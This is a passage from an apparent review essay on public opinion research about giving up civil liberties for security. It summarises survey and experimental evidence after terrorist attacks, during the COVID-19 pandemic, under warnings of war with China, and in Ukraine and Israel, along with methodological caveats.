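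This fits Trüdinger's idea of liberty threat. A terrorist attack gives people who expect the police to misuse a database more reason to want protection, but they still have the same reason to oppose the database. Such expectations may explain the racial difference, though it doesn't appear in every survey. In the survey by Huddy and colleagues, Black respondents perceived more threat than white respondents, but the two groups had similar views on identity cards and on monitoring calls and emails once the other factors were held constant.

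The wording of the questions may explain the disagreement. In their main questions, Davis and Silver had people choose between the view that fighting terrorism requires giving up some civil liberties and the view that freedom should come first even if some risk remains. Someone who distrusts the government would obviously choose the second. People can answer a question about an identity card without thinking about liberty.

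If trust is necessary, support should weaken when trust in government falls. Davis and Silver followed respondents over three waves between 2001 and 2004 for *The Attack on America and Civil Liberties Trade-Offs*. According to the Independent Institute's review of Davis's later book, the share of Americans who trusted political authorities rose above 60% immediately after the attacks and fell to about 30% by late 2004. Davis concludes that people stay willing to give up liberties only if they feel threatened and are ready to trust the government. Much else happened in those three years, including the invasion of Iraq, so the general decline in trust is weaker evidence than the differences between individuals.

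### Whether the measure seems to work

People also have little reason to accept an intrusive measure that they think is useless, however great the danger. Garcia and Geva (2016) tested this in *Security Versus Liberty in the Context of Counterterrorism*, an experiment using scenarios that varied the extent of the terrorist threat, how invasive the government's response was, and whether the terrorism was transnational or domestic. They gave each feature two versions and divided participants among the eight combinations.

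A greater threat made people more willing to accept reductions in civil liberties only when the terrorism was transnational and they thought the policy would effectively prevent attacks. When the attacker was domestic, neither a greater threat nor an effective policy made a difference, possibly because people imagine measures against foreign terrorists affecting foreigners, and measures against domestic terrorists affecting people like themselves.

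This part of the result is less secure than the rest because it depends on how effective participants thought the policy was, which was not one of the three features in the design. People who expect a policy to work may differ in other ways from people who don't, for example by trusting the government more. An effect that appears only under two conditions at once can also easily arise by chance, so it needs to be replicated.

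A 2007 survey of 1,036 Americans, which Krueger, Best and Johnson (2020) analysed in *Assessing Dimensions of the Security-Liberty Trade-off in the United States*, gives some independent support. Interviewers asked whether each of five measures, including reading ordinary people's emails, wiretapping and X-ray scans at airports, would reduce terrorism, and separately whether it violated privacy. People who perceived more threat were more supportive of the measures only if they thought at least three of the five would reduce terrorism. About half the sample thought two or fewer would, and among them perceived threat had no significant relationship with support.

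The same survey casts doubt on the idea that people trade liberty for security. Someone faces that trade-off only if they think a measure both works and violates privacy. Between 6% and 26% of respondents thought so, depending on the measure. When asked about reading emails, 52% thought it would violate privacy and wouldn't work, while 19% thought it would work without violating privacy. Most respondents therefore faced no trade-off that a threat could settle. A threat could still increase support by making a measure that people already considered useful and harmless seem more urgent.

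Beliefs about effectiveness also depend on politics. Among the respondents who knew least about surveillance policy, supporters of President Bush were 23 percentage points more likely than his opponents to rate the measures as highly effective. Among those who knew most, the gap was 53 points. Krueger and colleagues take this as a sign that people adopt the arguments of leaders they already like, and that well-informed people hear more of those arguments. Some respondents may also have supported a policy first and then decided that it worked.

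### The attacker, the target and the party

Jäger (2023), in *Security vs. civil liberties*, ran an experiment in Germany that separates several of these influences. In June 2022, 2,045 people read a short text about an imaginary terrorist attack in which an explosion injured several people. Politicians then proposed monitoring phone calls, letters, emails, social media and private chats. Jäger randomly varied four details:

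- the attackers were Islamist, right-wing, climate-radical or unspecified
- the attack was a serious danger to people like the reader, was no such danger, or the text didn't mention this
- the politicians came from the Greens, from the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), or from an unspecified party
- the monitoring covered every citizen, only suspects, or an unspecified group

Participants rated their support for the monitoring from 1 to 10. The attackers' ideology made no difference to support, even among people whose own politics were a milder version of it. Who was monitored had a substantial effect. Compared with the version that didn't specify this, support was 0.66 points higher for targeted surveillance and 0.57 points lower for dragnet surveillance.

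Naming a party also lowered support, by 0.49 points for the Greens and 0.91 for the AfD. The loss came from people who disliked the party. The 72% of the sample who disliked the AfD rated its proposal about two points lower than other people did. But people who liked the AfD did not rate its proposal higher than people who felt neutral about the party, and the same was true of the Greens. A party label could therefore reduce support for a surveillance policy without attracting new supporters. After a real attack, the parties may agree on a response, which would probably make this loss smaller.

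A sentence telling readers that they were in danger did not raise support, but it also did not make them feel more threatened, apparently because everyone in the experiment had just imagined a bombing. The experiment therefore can't show what happens to support when perceived threat rises.

Jäger found that readers told they were in danger supported targeted surveillance significantly more than dragnet surveillance, while readers told they weren't in danger made no clear distinction. Jäger suggests that people under threat don't want the extra burden of being watched. The finding needs confirming before anyone relies on it, because Jäger hadn't predicted it and the manipulation didn't change how threatened people felt.

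Jäger found no effect of the attacker's ideology, while Garcia and Geva found the attacker's origin decisive, but these results may be compatible because the experiments measured different things. Jäger compared the level of support after different kinds of attack, whereas Garcia and Geva looked at how much support rose as the threat grew. Domestic and foreign attackers could produce the same average support even if support rose with the threat only when the attackers were foreign. The populations and policies also differed, so the experiments don't settle whether Germans would react to a far-right bombing as strongly as to an Islamist one.

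### Security justifications in democracies and autocracies

Nearly all of this evidence comes from countries where voters can remove the government. The International Social Survey Programme puts the same questions to people in many countries, which allows a rough comparison with less democratic ones. One round of interviews, held between 2015 and 2018, included two questions about surveillance. One was whether the government should have the right to monitor emails and other information exchanged on the internet. The other mentioned measures "in the name of national security" and then asked about collecting information on anyone in the country without their knowledge.

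Among more than 22,000 people in 29 countries, acceptance of surveillance was higher on average for the question that mentioned national security than for the one about emails. A third of people were more favourable when national security was mentioned, 47% gave the same answer to both questions and 20% were less favourable. The difference was largest in liberal democracies such as Norway and Sweden. In Hungary, India and Turkey, people accepted surveillance less when the question mentioned security. One possible explanation is that Swedes associate "national security" with foreign attackers, while people in countries where officials have used the phrase against the government's domestic opponents associate it with those opponents.

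This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. The two questions describe different kinds of surveillance, only the second mentions secrecy, and they always came in the same order. Secret files on "anyone" may sound much worse in a country that has had a political police force, whatever reason the government gives. The pattern could mean that security justifications backfire under more autocratic governments, but it could also mean that people there particularly dislike secret surveillance.

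People who had voted for the governing party weren't significantly more responsive to the security justification than people who hadn't. This may not contradict Davis and Silver's finding about trust, because a vote is a crude measure of trust. People can vote for a party because of its tax policy and still not want it to read their messages. They may also judge the courts, the police and the intelligence services separately from the governing party.

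### Would people give up the same rights to fight crime?

Jeffery Mondak and Jon Hurwitz (2012) doubt that terrorism explains most people's willingness to give up civil liberties. They asked Americans about powers such as searches without a warrant, compelled testimony from suspects and the indefinite detention of US citizens before trial. On average, nearly 40% would accept such powers to combat terrorism, according to a summary by the political scientist John Sides. Almost as many would accept them to fight serious crime. Mondak and Hurwitz conclude that most of these people don't value the liberties very much in general, rather than making an exception for terrorism.

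This is a serious objection to the common practice of crediting an attack with all the support for harsh measures that a later poll finds. Suppose 40% of respondents favour detention without trial for terrorism suspects, but 37% would also favour it for burglars and murderers. Then only three points would be specific to terrorism. The objection also fits Hetherington and Suhay's finding that authoritarian Americans support restrictive policies even when they don't feel threatened.

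But crime is frightening too, so someone who would let the police search homes without a warrant to catch a murderer may also be responding to a threat. Mondak and Hurwitz compare one danger with another, which can show that terrorism isn't special, but not how many people would accept these powers if they felt safe. Their results also provide little evidence about how views change. A large group could hold the same views in every situation while a smaller group moved towards those views after an attack, and the before-and-after comparisons in London would detect only the smaller group.

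In the survey by Huddy and colleagues, support for monitoring ordinary people's calls and emails was 16 points higher at high perceived threat than at low. After the Manchester bombing, the share of Britons naming terrorism as the main issue rose by about 20 points. If an attack moved a fifth of people from the low end of the threat scale to the high end, a rough calculation suggests that support for monitoring would rise by only about three points, from 31% to 34%, even if perceived threat caused the entire 16-point difference.

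Under the bell-curve assumption, shifts in security attitudes as large as those after the London Bridge attacks would raise the same 31% by about four to seven points. Perceived threat could therefore account for much of the change after an attack, and the rest could come from anger, party leaders' arguments or news coverage. These figures combine two countries and several questions, so they are only a check that a modest threat effect is plausible.

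Even allowing for Mondak and Hurwitz's objection, threat therefore has a real effect on support. Many of the added supporters are probably less authoritarian citizens who would otherwise have opposed the measure. Their support is likely to be less stable than that of people who would accept the same powers against burglars, because it depends on still seeing a danger, trusting the government and believing the measure works.

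## What did the COVID-19 pandemic show about giving up rights for safety?

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments restricted almost everyone, so people had to decide whether to give up their own liberties. After a terrorist attack, by contrast, many people expect the government to use its new powers on other people.

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues, 2023) studied the choice between rights and safety using about 550,000 survey responses from 15 countries. Nearly all of the responses came from a weekly online survey of about 1,000 people in each of 13 countries, from the end of March 2020 to January 2021. A separate in-depth survey of 13,352 people in seven countries, in March and April 2020, included an experiment and covered China and South Korea, which were not in the weekly survey.

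In their main question, Alsan and colleagues asked people how strongly they agreed, from 0 to 10, that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms in such a crisis to protect the health of the whole society. They also asked about letting the government access personal data, control the media and suspend democratic procedures. They counted any answer above 5 as willing. Early in the pandemic, 77% of respondents were willing to sacrifice their own rights. The figure was 83% in China, about 61% in the United States and 42% in Japan. All these figures are probably higher because the question included a good reason to agree, protecting society's health.

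The researchers also measured "health insecurity". In the weekly survey, this was the average of how worried people were about their own health, the health of elderly people and the health system's ability to cope. This measure therefore doesn't separate personal from collective threat, or perceived threat from anxiety. The in-depth survey asked whether the disease threatened people in the country and whether hospitals had enough capacity. Those questions come closer to measuring collective threat alone.

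### Risk and thresholds

Alsan and colleagues describe the choice with a simple model. Each person perceives some level of health risk, R, and has a threshold, c, for each liberty. The person is willing to give up that liberty when

R > c

Suppose a woman in Milan rates risk from 0 to 10 and would accept phone tracking once her rating reaches 4, government control of the media at 6 and the suspension of democratic procedures at 9. If she rates the risk at 5, she accepts only the tracking. When the local hospital fills up, she raises her rating to 7 and accepts media control as well. Her neighbour also rates the risk at 7, but his threshold for phone tracking is 8, so he still refuses tracking.

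When perceived risk rises, the change in public support depends on how many people have thresholds between the old and new levels of risk. If 20 in every 100 people have a threshold for phone tracking between 5 and 7, a rise in everyone's perceived risk from 5 to 7 adds 20 percentage points of support. If only 3 in 100 have a threshold in that range for suspending democratic procedures, the same rise adds 3 points. The bell-curve formula for turning Cohen's d into percentages is a version of this model in which the difference between perceived risk (R) and the threshold (c) follows a normal distribution.

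A crisis could raise R or lower the threshold c, and Alsan and colleagues don't try to separate the two. Someone whose threshold stayed the same should want the liberty back once the danger passes, while someone whose threshold fell may not. Willingness to sacrifice rights declined as worry about health fell in the spring of 2020. The American Economic Association's *Trading rights for health security during the pandemic* reports that it had dropped significantly in many countries after about four months. The decline fits a change in R, though people may also have grown tired of lockdowns.

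### Does health insecurity cause the change?

In the weekly survey, people whose health insecurity was one standard deviation higher were about 11 percentage points more likely to be willing to give up their rights. The difference ranged from 4 points in Singapore to 15 in the United States. The link may not be causal, because someone who cares a lot about elderly neighbours might both worry more and accept more restrictions.

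To deal with this, Alsan and colleagues used an instrument, something that changes people's health insecurity and affects their answers only through that insecurity. Their first instrument was the COVID-19 death rate in the respondent's region that week. They compared each region with itself in other weeks and removed changes that happened everywhere at once. If deaths jumped in Lombardy but not in Sicily, they could test whether people in Lombardy became more worried, and more willing to give up rights, relative to people in Sicily.

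Regional deaths had real but small effects. When the measure of regional deaths was one standard deviation higher, health insecurity was 0.073 standard deviations higher and willingness to sacrifice one's own rights was 0.8 points higher. Dividing the increase in willingness by the increase in health insecurity gives the effect of one standard deviation of health insecurity, which is 10.5 points when calculated from the unrounded figures.

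The second instrument was information given to a random half of the participants in the in-depth survey, except in China. They learned how quickly an unchecked virus spreads, and saw photographs of overwhelmed hospitals and graphics explaining how social distancing slows transmission. This raised their health insecurity by 0.128 standard deviations. Scaled up in the same way, the effect on willingness to sacrifice one's own rights was 16 points.

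The table shows the effects of one standard deviation of health insecurity, in percentage points.

| Respondent is willing to | Share willing, weekly survey | Effect estimated from regional deaths | Effect estimated from information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice own rights | 75% | +10.5 | +16.0 |
| Relax privacy protections | 57% | +12.9 | +20.3 |
| Let the government control the media | 61% | +17.4 | +21.1 |
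| Suspend democratic procedures | 57% | +22.9 | +13.8 (not significant) |

The experiment also greatly increased support for a strong leader who doesn't have to bother with the legislature and elections, but people's rating of democracy as a political system didn't clearly change.

Alsan and colleagues find that the effects of a one-standard-deviation rise in health insecurity amount to 68–83% of the gap between the average Chinese and American respondent. But neither instrument came close to raising health insecurity that much. The information raised it by 0.128 standard deviations, which increased willingness to sacrifice one's own rights by only about 2 points (16 × 0.128). The 16-point estimate is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1 to 31 points. The study is therefore good evidence that health insecurity makes people more willing to give up rights, but weaker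 evidence about how far a much bigger scare would move them.

### Where the instruments could fail

Both estimates assume that the instrument affects answers only through health insecurity, much like the excludability assumption in studies of terrorist attacks. A rise in local deaths could break this assumption if it also leads politicians to appeal for sacrifice, prompts stricter rules or damages trust in the government. Alsan and colleagues controlled for lockdowns, the strictness of national policy and whether people thought the government was responding properly. The result also held when they compared the same people over time. But the controls would miss many regional rules that fell short of a lockdown.

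Even a minor violation matters because the method scales up a small change. If a quarter of the 0.8-point rise came from something other than health insecurity, the true effect would be about 8 points instead of 10.5.

The information experiment avoids these problems, but it taught participants that distancing works, so restrictions may have seemed more effective as well as more urgent. Studies of terrorism suggest that beliefs about effectiveness matter a great deal. But the information didn't make people more willing to give up freedom of movement, where the effect should have been largest if the information worked mainly by making restrictions look effective.

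The two instruments are open to different errors, so their broad agreement makes a causal effect more believable.

### Phone tracking and contact-tracing apps

For some policies, the in-depth survey asked respondents how many of every 100 COVID-19 deaths a measure would have to prevent before they would support it. In the comparison group, the average answer was 49 for tracking the phone locations and contacts of people who had tested positive, and 55 for tracking everyone's. A one-standard-deviation increase in health insecurity lowered these figures by about 11 and 14 deaths, respectively. Few respondents probably had an exact number in mind, so the change is more informative than the starting level.

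Public support for tracking everyone was surprisingly close to support for tracking only the sick. In Jäger's experiment on terrorism, by contrast, Germans clearly preferred monitoring suspects to monitoring all citizens. Mass surveillance may be easier to justify in a pandemic, since anyone could be infected without knowing it.

Alsan and colleagues also tested whether people would act on their answers by offering them a link to a contact-tracing app developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In the comparison group, 47.5% wanted the link. An increase of one standard deviation in health insecurity raised that share by 22 percentage points. The information raised insecurity by only a fraction of a standard deviation, so it raised the share by about 3 points. The researchers treat wanting the link as willingness to download the app, but asking for a link takes much less commitment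 than installing an app and leaving it on for months.

A later validation survey used a somewhat harder test. Participants chose whether the researchers should donate $1,000 to organisations such as Privacy International, knowing that one randomly selected participant's choice would count. They also decided whether the researchers should promote petitions against lockdowns, curfews and vaccine mandates. These choices correlated strongly with participants' survey answers about rights, so the answers probably reflect more than a wish to sound public-spirited.

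### Why were disadvantaged groups less willing?

In the in-depth survey, the poorest quarter of respondents were 14 points less willing to sacrifice their rights than the richest quarter. People without a degree were 7 points less willing than graduates, and Black Americans were 8 points less willing than white Americans. These gaps remained when Alsan and colleagues controlled for health insecurity, so differences in health insecurity don't explain them. In the model's terms, the disadvantaged groups seem to have had higher thresholds.

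Alsan and colleagues suggest that Black Americans' long struggle for equal rights has made them more aware of the danger of giving those rights up. Disadvantaged people also depend more on ordinary democratic freedoms because they have fewer other ways to gain political influence, such as lobbying or donations.

A simpler explanation for part of the income gap may be that lockdowns cost poorer people more, because fewer of them could work from home. But Black respondents were also about 20% less willing than white respondents to relax privacy protections, which wouldn't have cost them wages. The racial gap disappeared for the most extreme policies, such as tracking everyone or arresting people outside their homes.

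Evidence from South Korea gives some support to the idea that experience of repression makes people protective of their rights. People who had fled the North during the Korean War, or whose close relatives had, were substantially less willing to sacrifice their rights than other South Koreans. The German evidence is mixed. Alsan and colleagues found that people born in East Germany became less willing than West Germans to sacrifice their rights as the pandemic went on. But Katrin Schmelz (2021) found that support for containment measures fell less among people who had lived in the East.

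Greater health insecurity narrowed the gap between richer and poorer people in willingness to give up rights, but it was associated with a wider gap between Black and white Americans. The wider racial gap resembles Davis and Silver's finding that distrustful Americans resisted giving up liberties after 9/11 no matter how threatened they felt.

### Fear, anger and trust

European evidence suggests that fear can lead people to support restrictions on civil liberties even when they distrust their government. *Emotions, governmental trust and support for the restriction of civil liberties* (Vasilopoulos, Mcavay and colleagues, 2023) used a panel survey of 11,405 people in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, conducted in March, April and December 2020. About half of them answered more than once. Respondents rated their fear, anger and hope about the pandemic, and their support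 for mobile phone surveillance and for curfews enforced by the police and army.

When people became more afraid, they also became more supportive of both measures. Because this result compares each person with themselves, stable differences between people, such as personality, can't explain it. In a model that also compared different people, the chance of fully supporting a measure was 20 to 30 percentage points higher when fear was high than when it was low. Anger had little effect.

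Fear raised support for curfews and phone surveillance most among people who distrusted the government. At the highest level of fear, they supported curfews as much as people who trusted the government did. The gap in support for phone surveillance shrank but did not close. The evidence on surveillance was also less consistent across countries. When the researchers analysed each country separately, fear had no statistically significant effect on support for surveillance in France, Italy or Austria.

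These results seem to contradict Huddy and colleagues, who found that perceived threat raised Americans' support for surveillance after 9/11 while anxiety had no clear effect. But Huddy and colleagues compared anxious and calm people who perceived the same level of threat. Vasilopoulos and colleagues didn't control for how likely people thought harm was, so some of the effect they attribute to fear may come from perceived threat. Alternatively, fear may lead people to accept whatever seems cautious, which means staying at home during a pandemic but could have meant opposing a war after 9/11.

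### Do people give up political rights as easily?

*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* found that health insecurity made people more willing to accept media control and, at least in the weekly survey, to suspend democratic procedures. *Support for liberal democracy in times of crisis* (Arceneaux, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about such rights. In May 2020, the researchers surveyed 1,450 Americans and 1,750 Britons using a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two randomly varied packages of policies. Some policies imposed everyday burdens, such as masks, distancing and phone tracing. Others, which the researchers call illiberal, restricted core political rights.

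Americans and Britons both tended to reject policy packages that censored the media or let the police fine and detain people without appeal. Americans also opposed banning all protests and postponing elections. Britons accepted a ban on protests as readily as protests with social distancing, and the timing of elections made little difference to them. Both groups liked packages that encouraged phone tracing, but when tracing was compulsory, Americans became less supportive and Britons slightly more so.

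People who were more afraid of catching COVID-19 rated every kind of restriction higher, but fear did not increase support for the illiberal ones in particular. This is compatible with the results in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, because a person can dislike censorship and still become more tolerant of it when frightened. Method also affects the results. In a conjoint experiment, people can often choose a package that fights the virus without censorship, whereas Alsan and colleagues asked about government control of the media on its own and gave a reason for it.

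Later research is less encouraging. In November 2021, 9,000 people in Germany, Hungary, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Spain chose between packages of measures for a future pandemic that would kill about 1 in 100 people without countermeasures. A ban on leaving home without a special reason made a package 8.5 percentage points less likely to be chosen, while compulsory contact tracing reduced its chances by only 1.7 points. On average, postponing elections, banning demonstrations and fining news media for false information made no clear difference.

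The experiment suggests that many people care more about going to the shops during an emergency than about voting on time. It doesn't show that they would accept the end of democracy, because the measures would initially last two months and fines for false information are milder than censorship. It also can't show whether a greater threat would have changed the answers, because everyone read about the same danger.

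Some experiments found no effect of threat. In August 2021, when infections were low, researchers asked half of their participants in Hungary and Romania to describe what had frightened them most during the pandemic. This made them more anxious but not more authoritarian, and it did not raise their support for authoritarian measures against the virus. One possible explanation, under the threshold model, is that remembering an old fear does not change how dangerous people think the present is, so R stays the same. *Democracy Amid Pandemic*, an Austrian survey experiment on support for illiberal policies, likewise reports that feeling affected by COVID-19 did not have the expected effect.

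### How disease differs from an attack

A virus has no intentions, so people have less reason to be angry or to want someone punished. This may be why anger mattered so little in the European panel. The pandemic studies therefore show more clearly how the wish for safety affects support than studies of terrorism do, where hostility to the attackers can also affect it. Hostility could still play a part in the pandemic, because some politicians blamed people for the disease. In Hungary, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán said that foreigners had brought it in.

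Pandemic restrictions also applied to the people who supported them. In the in-depth survey by Alsan and colleagues, 72% of the comparison group were willing to sacrifice their own rights and 71% were willing to limit other people's. Most Americans who backed special surveillance of Arabs after 9/11 would not have been subject to it themselves. Support for pandemic restrictions is therefore harder to dismiss as a willingness to restrict other people.

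But people also had better reasons to accept them. The risk of dying from COVID-19 was far greater than an American's yearly risk of dying in a terrorist attack, especially for older people, and almost everyone knew somebody who was vulnerable. Staying at home or sharing one's location could protect that person directly. Someone who accepts phone tracking for this purpose might still object if the police used the same data to look for suspects. Alsan and colleagues asked only about "the government", so their results can't show how many people would make that distinction.

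## Does the threat of war make people accept limits on liberty?

Like terrorism, war gives people an enemy to fear, but as in a pandemic, the state also demands sacrifices from almost everyone, through conscription, curfews or postponed elections. Someone who worries that a war might start faces a different choice from someone whose city is already under fire. Evidence on how people respond to the prospect of war comes mainly from experiments in the United States, while evidence from wars under way comes from opinion polls in Ukraine and Israel.

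### Warnings of a war with China

*Liberties and Partisanship under Straining US-China Relations* (bin Oslan, 2025) tested whether people give up liberties more readily when a warning of war comes from their own political side. The 3,281 American adults in the experiment all read that a conflict with China was more likely than at any point since the Cold War, that China was spying on Americans, and that it could disable power grids with cyberattacks. The text attributed the warning to a think tank that was randomly described as non-partisan, Democratic-leaning or Republican-leaning.

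Participants then answered six questions on scales from 1 to 7, where higher numbers meant more restriction. The questions included whether the authorities should inspect social media content more often "in the interest of national security", whether participants would support a politician who wanted to ban certain platforms for the same reason, and whether the president may ignore Supreme Court decisions on matters relevant to national security.

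After the non-partisan warning, the average answer was 4.7 for inspection, 4.3 for bans and 3.3 for ignoring the court. The midpoint is 4, so people leaned towards controls on social media and against letting the president ignore the court. Attributing the warning to a partisan think tank changed the average by no more than 0.13 points on any of the six questions, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

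An overall average can hide opposite reactions from the two parties. The table shows the averages for each party, calculated from bin Oslan's estimates.

| Measure | Participants | Non-partisan source | Democratic-leaning source | Republican-leaning source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect social media more often | Democrats | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| | Republicans | 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Ban certain platforms | Democrats | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
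| | Republicans | 4.9 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| President may ignore the Supreme Court | Democrats | 3.4 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| | Republicans | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Democrats hardly reacted to the source of the warning. Republicans became less supportive of inspection and bans when the warning came from a Democratic-leaning think tank, as expected. But a warning from their own side also made them less willing to let the president ignore the court. bin Oslan suggests that any mention of a party reminded Republicans that a Democrat, Joe Biden, was president and would hold the new powers. This would fit Davis and Silver's finding that distrustful people resist giving up liberties, but it is an explanation after the fact. Only three of the twelve tests comparing the parties' reactions were statistically significant, and a think tank is a much less influential messenger than a party leader.

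The experiment can't show whether the threat of war raises support for these measures, because every group read a warning. Without one, the average of 4.7 for inspection might have been lower or the same. The interviews took place from 16 to 20 October 2023, less than two weeks after Hamas attacked Israel, so war was already in the news.

Myrick's 2019 experiment, which bin Oslan adapted, did include a group that read no warning. It tested whether a common enemy reduces polarisation between Democrats and Republicans. Reading about the danger from China made the 2,500 participants more willing to accept military force. When non-partisan experts gave the warning, the parties moved closer together in how threatening they found China. When the same warning came from the Trump administration, only Republicans became more alarmed. The gap between the parties in support for using force roughly doubled,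 growing by about nine percentage points. None of the warnings clearly reduced the parties' dislike of each other.

Myrick also examined 1,457 Gallup polls and found that Democrats and Republicans disagreed somewhat less about the president during international crises. By the next poll, usually a week or two later, the effect had shrunk by half. A foreign threat therefore seems unlikely to unite Americans behind their government for long.

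Yeung and Xu repeated the experiment in September 2023 and added a warning from the Biden administration. This time, the warning raised support in both parties for tougher policies, such as higher military spending and limits on scientific exchange with China, no matter who gave it. Yeung and Xu think this is because the parties had come to agree that China was a threat. If so, a warning divides people mainly when they already disagree about the danger.

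Both of these experiments measured views on foreign policy, so they don't show how far the prospect of war raises support for surveillance either.

Comparisons between countries don't settle the question either. In 2016, two years after Russia seized Crimea, the International Social Survey Programme asked people in 19 European countries about five kinds of government surveillance. On average, about 70% accepted phone tapping and 34% accepted monitoring of the internet. Finland and Latvia both border Russia, but support in Finland was above average for all five kinds, while support in Latvia was below average for four. Support was generally lower in post-communist countries and among people who thought many politicians were corrupt. Researchers have since discussed these answers in light of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the interviews took place about six years before it.

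### Ukraine since 2022

Support for democracy in Ukraine rose sharply after the invasion of February 2022, which challenges the idea that danger makes people turn away from democracy. *Geosocietal Support for Democracy*, by Alexseev and Dembitskyi, reports this rise among 475 people whom researchers at Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences interviewed before and after the invasion. *Victory-in-freedom* describes a three-wave panel of 329 people whose support for democracy and freedom of speech held up from November 2021 to June 2023. In 2023, over 80% said that democracy was very or mostly important to them personally, according to PONARS Eurasia's *For Victory in Freedom*, and the results for free speech were almost the same. People who had suffered losses in the war valued democracy about as much as they had a year earlier.

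Yet in July 2022, during the panel's second wave, 58% of Ukrainians told the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) that a strong leader was more important to the country "now" than a democratic system, while 27% put the democratic system first. Bukvy's *59% Ukrainians believe democratic system is more important than a strong leader* reports that by December 2023 these shares had reversed, to 32% for the leader and 59% for the system.

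The word "now" may explain the apparent conflict between the two surveys. A person can value democracy highly and still want one leader firmly in command while an invading army is advancing. A poll only about the leader would have suggested that Ukrainians were abandoning democracy, and the panel alone would not have shown how much power they were prepared to give the president temporarily.

Answers about freedom and security moved in the same direction as those about the strong leader. The Democratic Initiatives Foundation, a Ukrainian research organisation, asked people to choose between accepting some danger for personal freedom and giving some of their rights to the state for security. In August 2022, 35% chose freedom and 39% security. In a later survey, 46% chose freedom and 34% security, while the rest couldn't decide. Both this series and the KIIS figures began after the invasion,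 so they can't show how much the outbreak of war changed opinion.

Most Ukrainians have also accepted the suspension of elections. In September 2025, only 9% favoured holding them while the war continued, and KIIS got the same figure in a later poll, according to Hromadske's *Less than 10% of citizens support holding elections in Ukraine*. In the later poll, another 25% would hold elections after a ceasefire with security guarantees, and 57% only after a final peace. People who support democracy may still oppose wartime elections, because soldiers at the front and people under occupation would struggle to vote, and a queue outside a polling station would be an easy target.

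The figure also depends on the question. prm.ua's *Over 85% of Ukrainians support democracy even during war* describes a survey in which 43% considered elections under martial law appropriate, up from 16% in August 2023. That is far above 9%, perhaps because people who accept wartime elections in principle may still choose a later date when a pollster offers one.

Ukrainians have been much less willing to give up criticism of the government. The Kyiv Independent's *Around 90% of Ukrainians believe government should be criticized even during war* reports a KIIS survey of 1,008 adults, in which around 90% thought people should criticise the government even during the war. KIIS also asked people who thought the country was moving towards authoritarianism why they thought so. According to Euromaidan Press' *Half of Ukrainians believe country moving towards democracy, 41%* (2025), they often mentioned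 restrictions on speech, pressure on the media and the concentration of power, but only 4% mentioned the absence of elections.

These surveys have weaknesses that matter more in wartime. Pollsters generally can't reach people in occupied areas, and a panel may lose people who flee or join the army. Some respondents may hesitate to tell a stranger on the phone what they think of the government.

### Israel since October 2023

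In Israel, support for several liberties fell after Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023 and the war in Gaza began. Efrat's *The War has Weakened the Commitment of the Israeli Public to Democracy* compares two online surveys of about 1,500 people each, one from July 2023 and one from the eighth week of the war. The last column of the table gives the changes as Cohen's d, calculated under the bell-curve assumption.

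| View | July 2023 | November 2023 | Change (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even critics of the state should have free expression | 67% | 54% | −0.34 |
| The state should ban the activity of organisations that criticise it | 32% | 41% | +0.24 |
| Supports a strong leader who disregards parliament and elections | 27% | 34% | +0.20 |
| Israel should do more to give Arab citizens equal rights (Jews only) | 56% | 41% | −0.38 |
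| People who refuse to acknowledge Israel as the Jewish nation-state should lose the vote (Jews only) | 45% | 61% | +0.40 |

All these changes are larger than the 0.16 that Germann and colleagues estimated for an average Islamist attack. But July 2023 was an unusual baseline, because the government was trying to limit the power of the courts and huge protests had made many Israelis more protective of democracy.

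Bard (2025), in *How the October 7th War Shapes Jewish Attitudes toward Arabs' Voting Rights*, shows that the measured rise in support depends heavily on the starting point. She used eleven surveys, held between November 2021 and April 2025, that asked Jewish Israelis the question about losing the vote. On a scale from 0 to 1, average support rose by 0.13 between July and November 2023, from 0.48 to 0.61. But it rose by only 0.05 between the average of the six surveys before the attack (0.55) and the average of the five after it (0.60). The other changes in Efrat's table may be too large for the same reason.

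Support rose by 0.04 on both the left (from 0.27 to 0.31) and the right (from 0.69 to 0.73). Bard reports these as increases of 17% and 4%, which seem to fit Hetherington and Suhay's finding that threat mostly moves people who would normally object, but the percentages differ because the left started much lower. Voting behaviour supports that finding better, since opposition supporters moved by 0.09 and coalition supporters by 0.04.

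In *Crisis, Democracy, and Public Opinion*, Efrat, Cavari and colleagues tracked eight attitudes and found that support for liberal values fell only on subjects connected to the war, such as free speech and equality for Arab citizens. Views on freedom from religion and equality for same-sex couples stayed largely stable. *Changes in Israeli Public Opinion during the War in Gaza, 2023-2024* (Efrat, 2024) reports a separate series of surveys of about 1,500 people each. In September 2023, November 2023 and March 2024, just over half said democracy should prevail if Israel's Jewish and democratic characters conflict. Support for the death penalty for terrorists convicted of murder rose from 62% to 67% and then slipped to 65%.

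People can support a liberty in general but oppose it for particular groups. In July and late November 2023, about 70% of Israelis said that the state should protect the right to protest, and 73% said so in February 2024, according to the Israeli human rights organisation Zulat. But Al-Quds' *Israeli Poll* (2023) reports another November 2023 poll in which 69% largely supported banning demonstrations in sympathy with the people of Gaza. If both polls are accurate, at least roughly four in ten Israelis held both views.

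By February 2024, only a minority wanted to restrict any of the protests Zulat asked about, though its size depended on the cause. On the political right, 46% would restrict protests calling for an end to the war and less harm to uninvolved civilians in Gaza, while about three-quarters opposed restricting protests for the release of hostages.

Israel's Jewish and Arab citizens disagree sharply about measures that mainly affect Arabs. In polls from late 2024 described in The Jerusalem Post, 82% of Jews but only 27% of Arabs supported requiring universities to dismiss lecturers who had expressed support for terrorism. Similarly, 76% of Jews but only 17% of Arabs would make it easier to disqualify parties and candidates for supporting terrorism. Support among Jews was much lower for controversial bills unrelated to terrorism. For example, only 28% wanted to privatise the public broadcaster.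 The polls have no pre-war figures, so they can't show how much of the support for the anti-terrorism measures came from the war.

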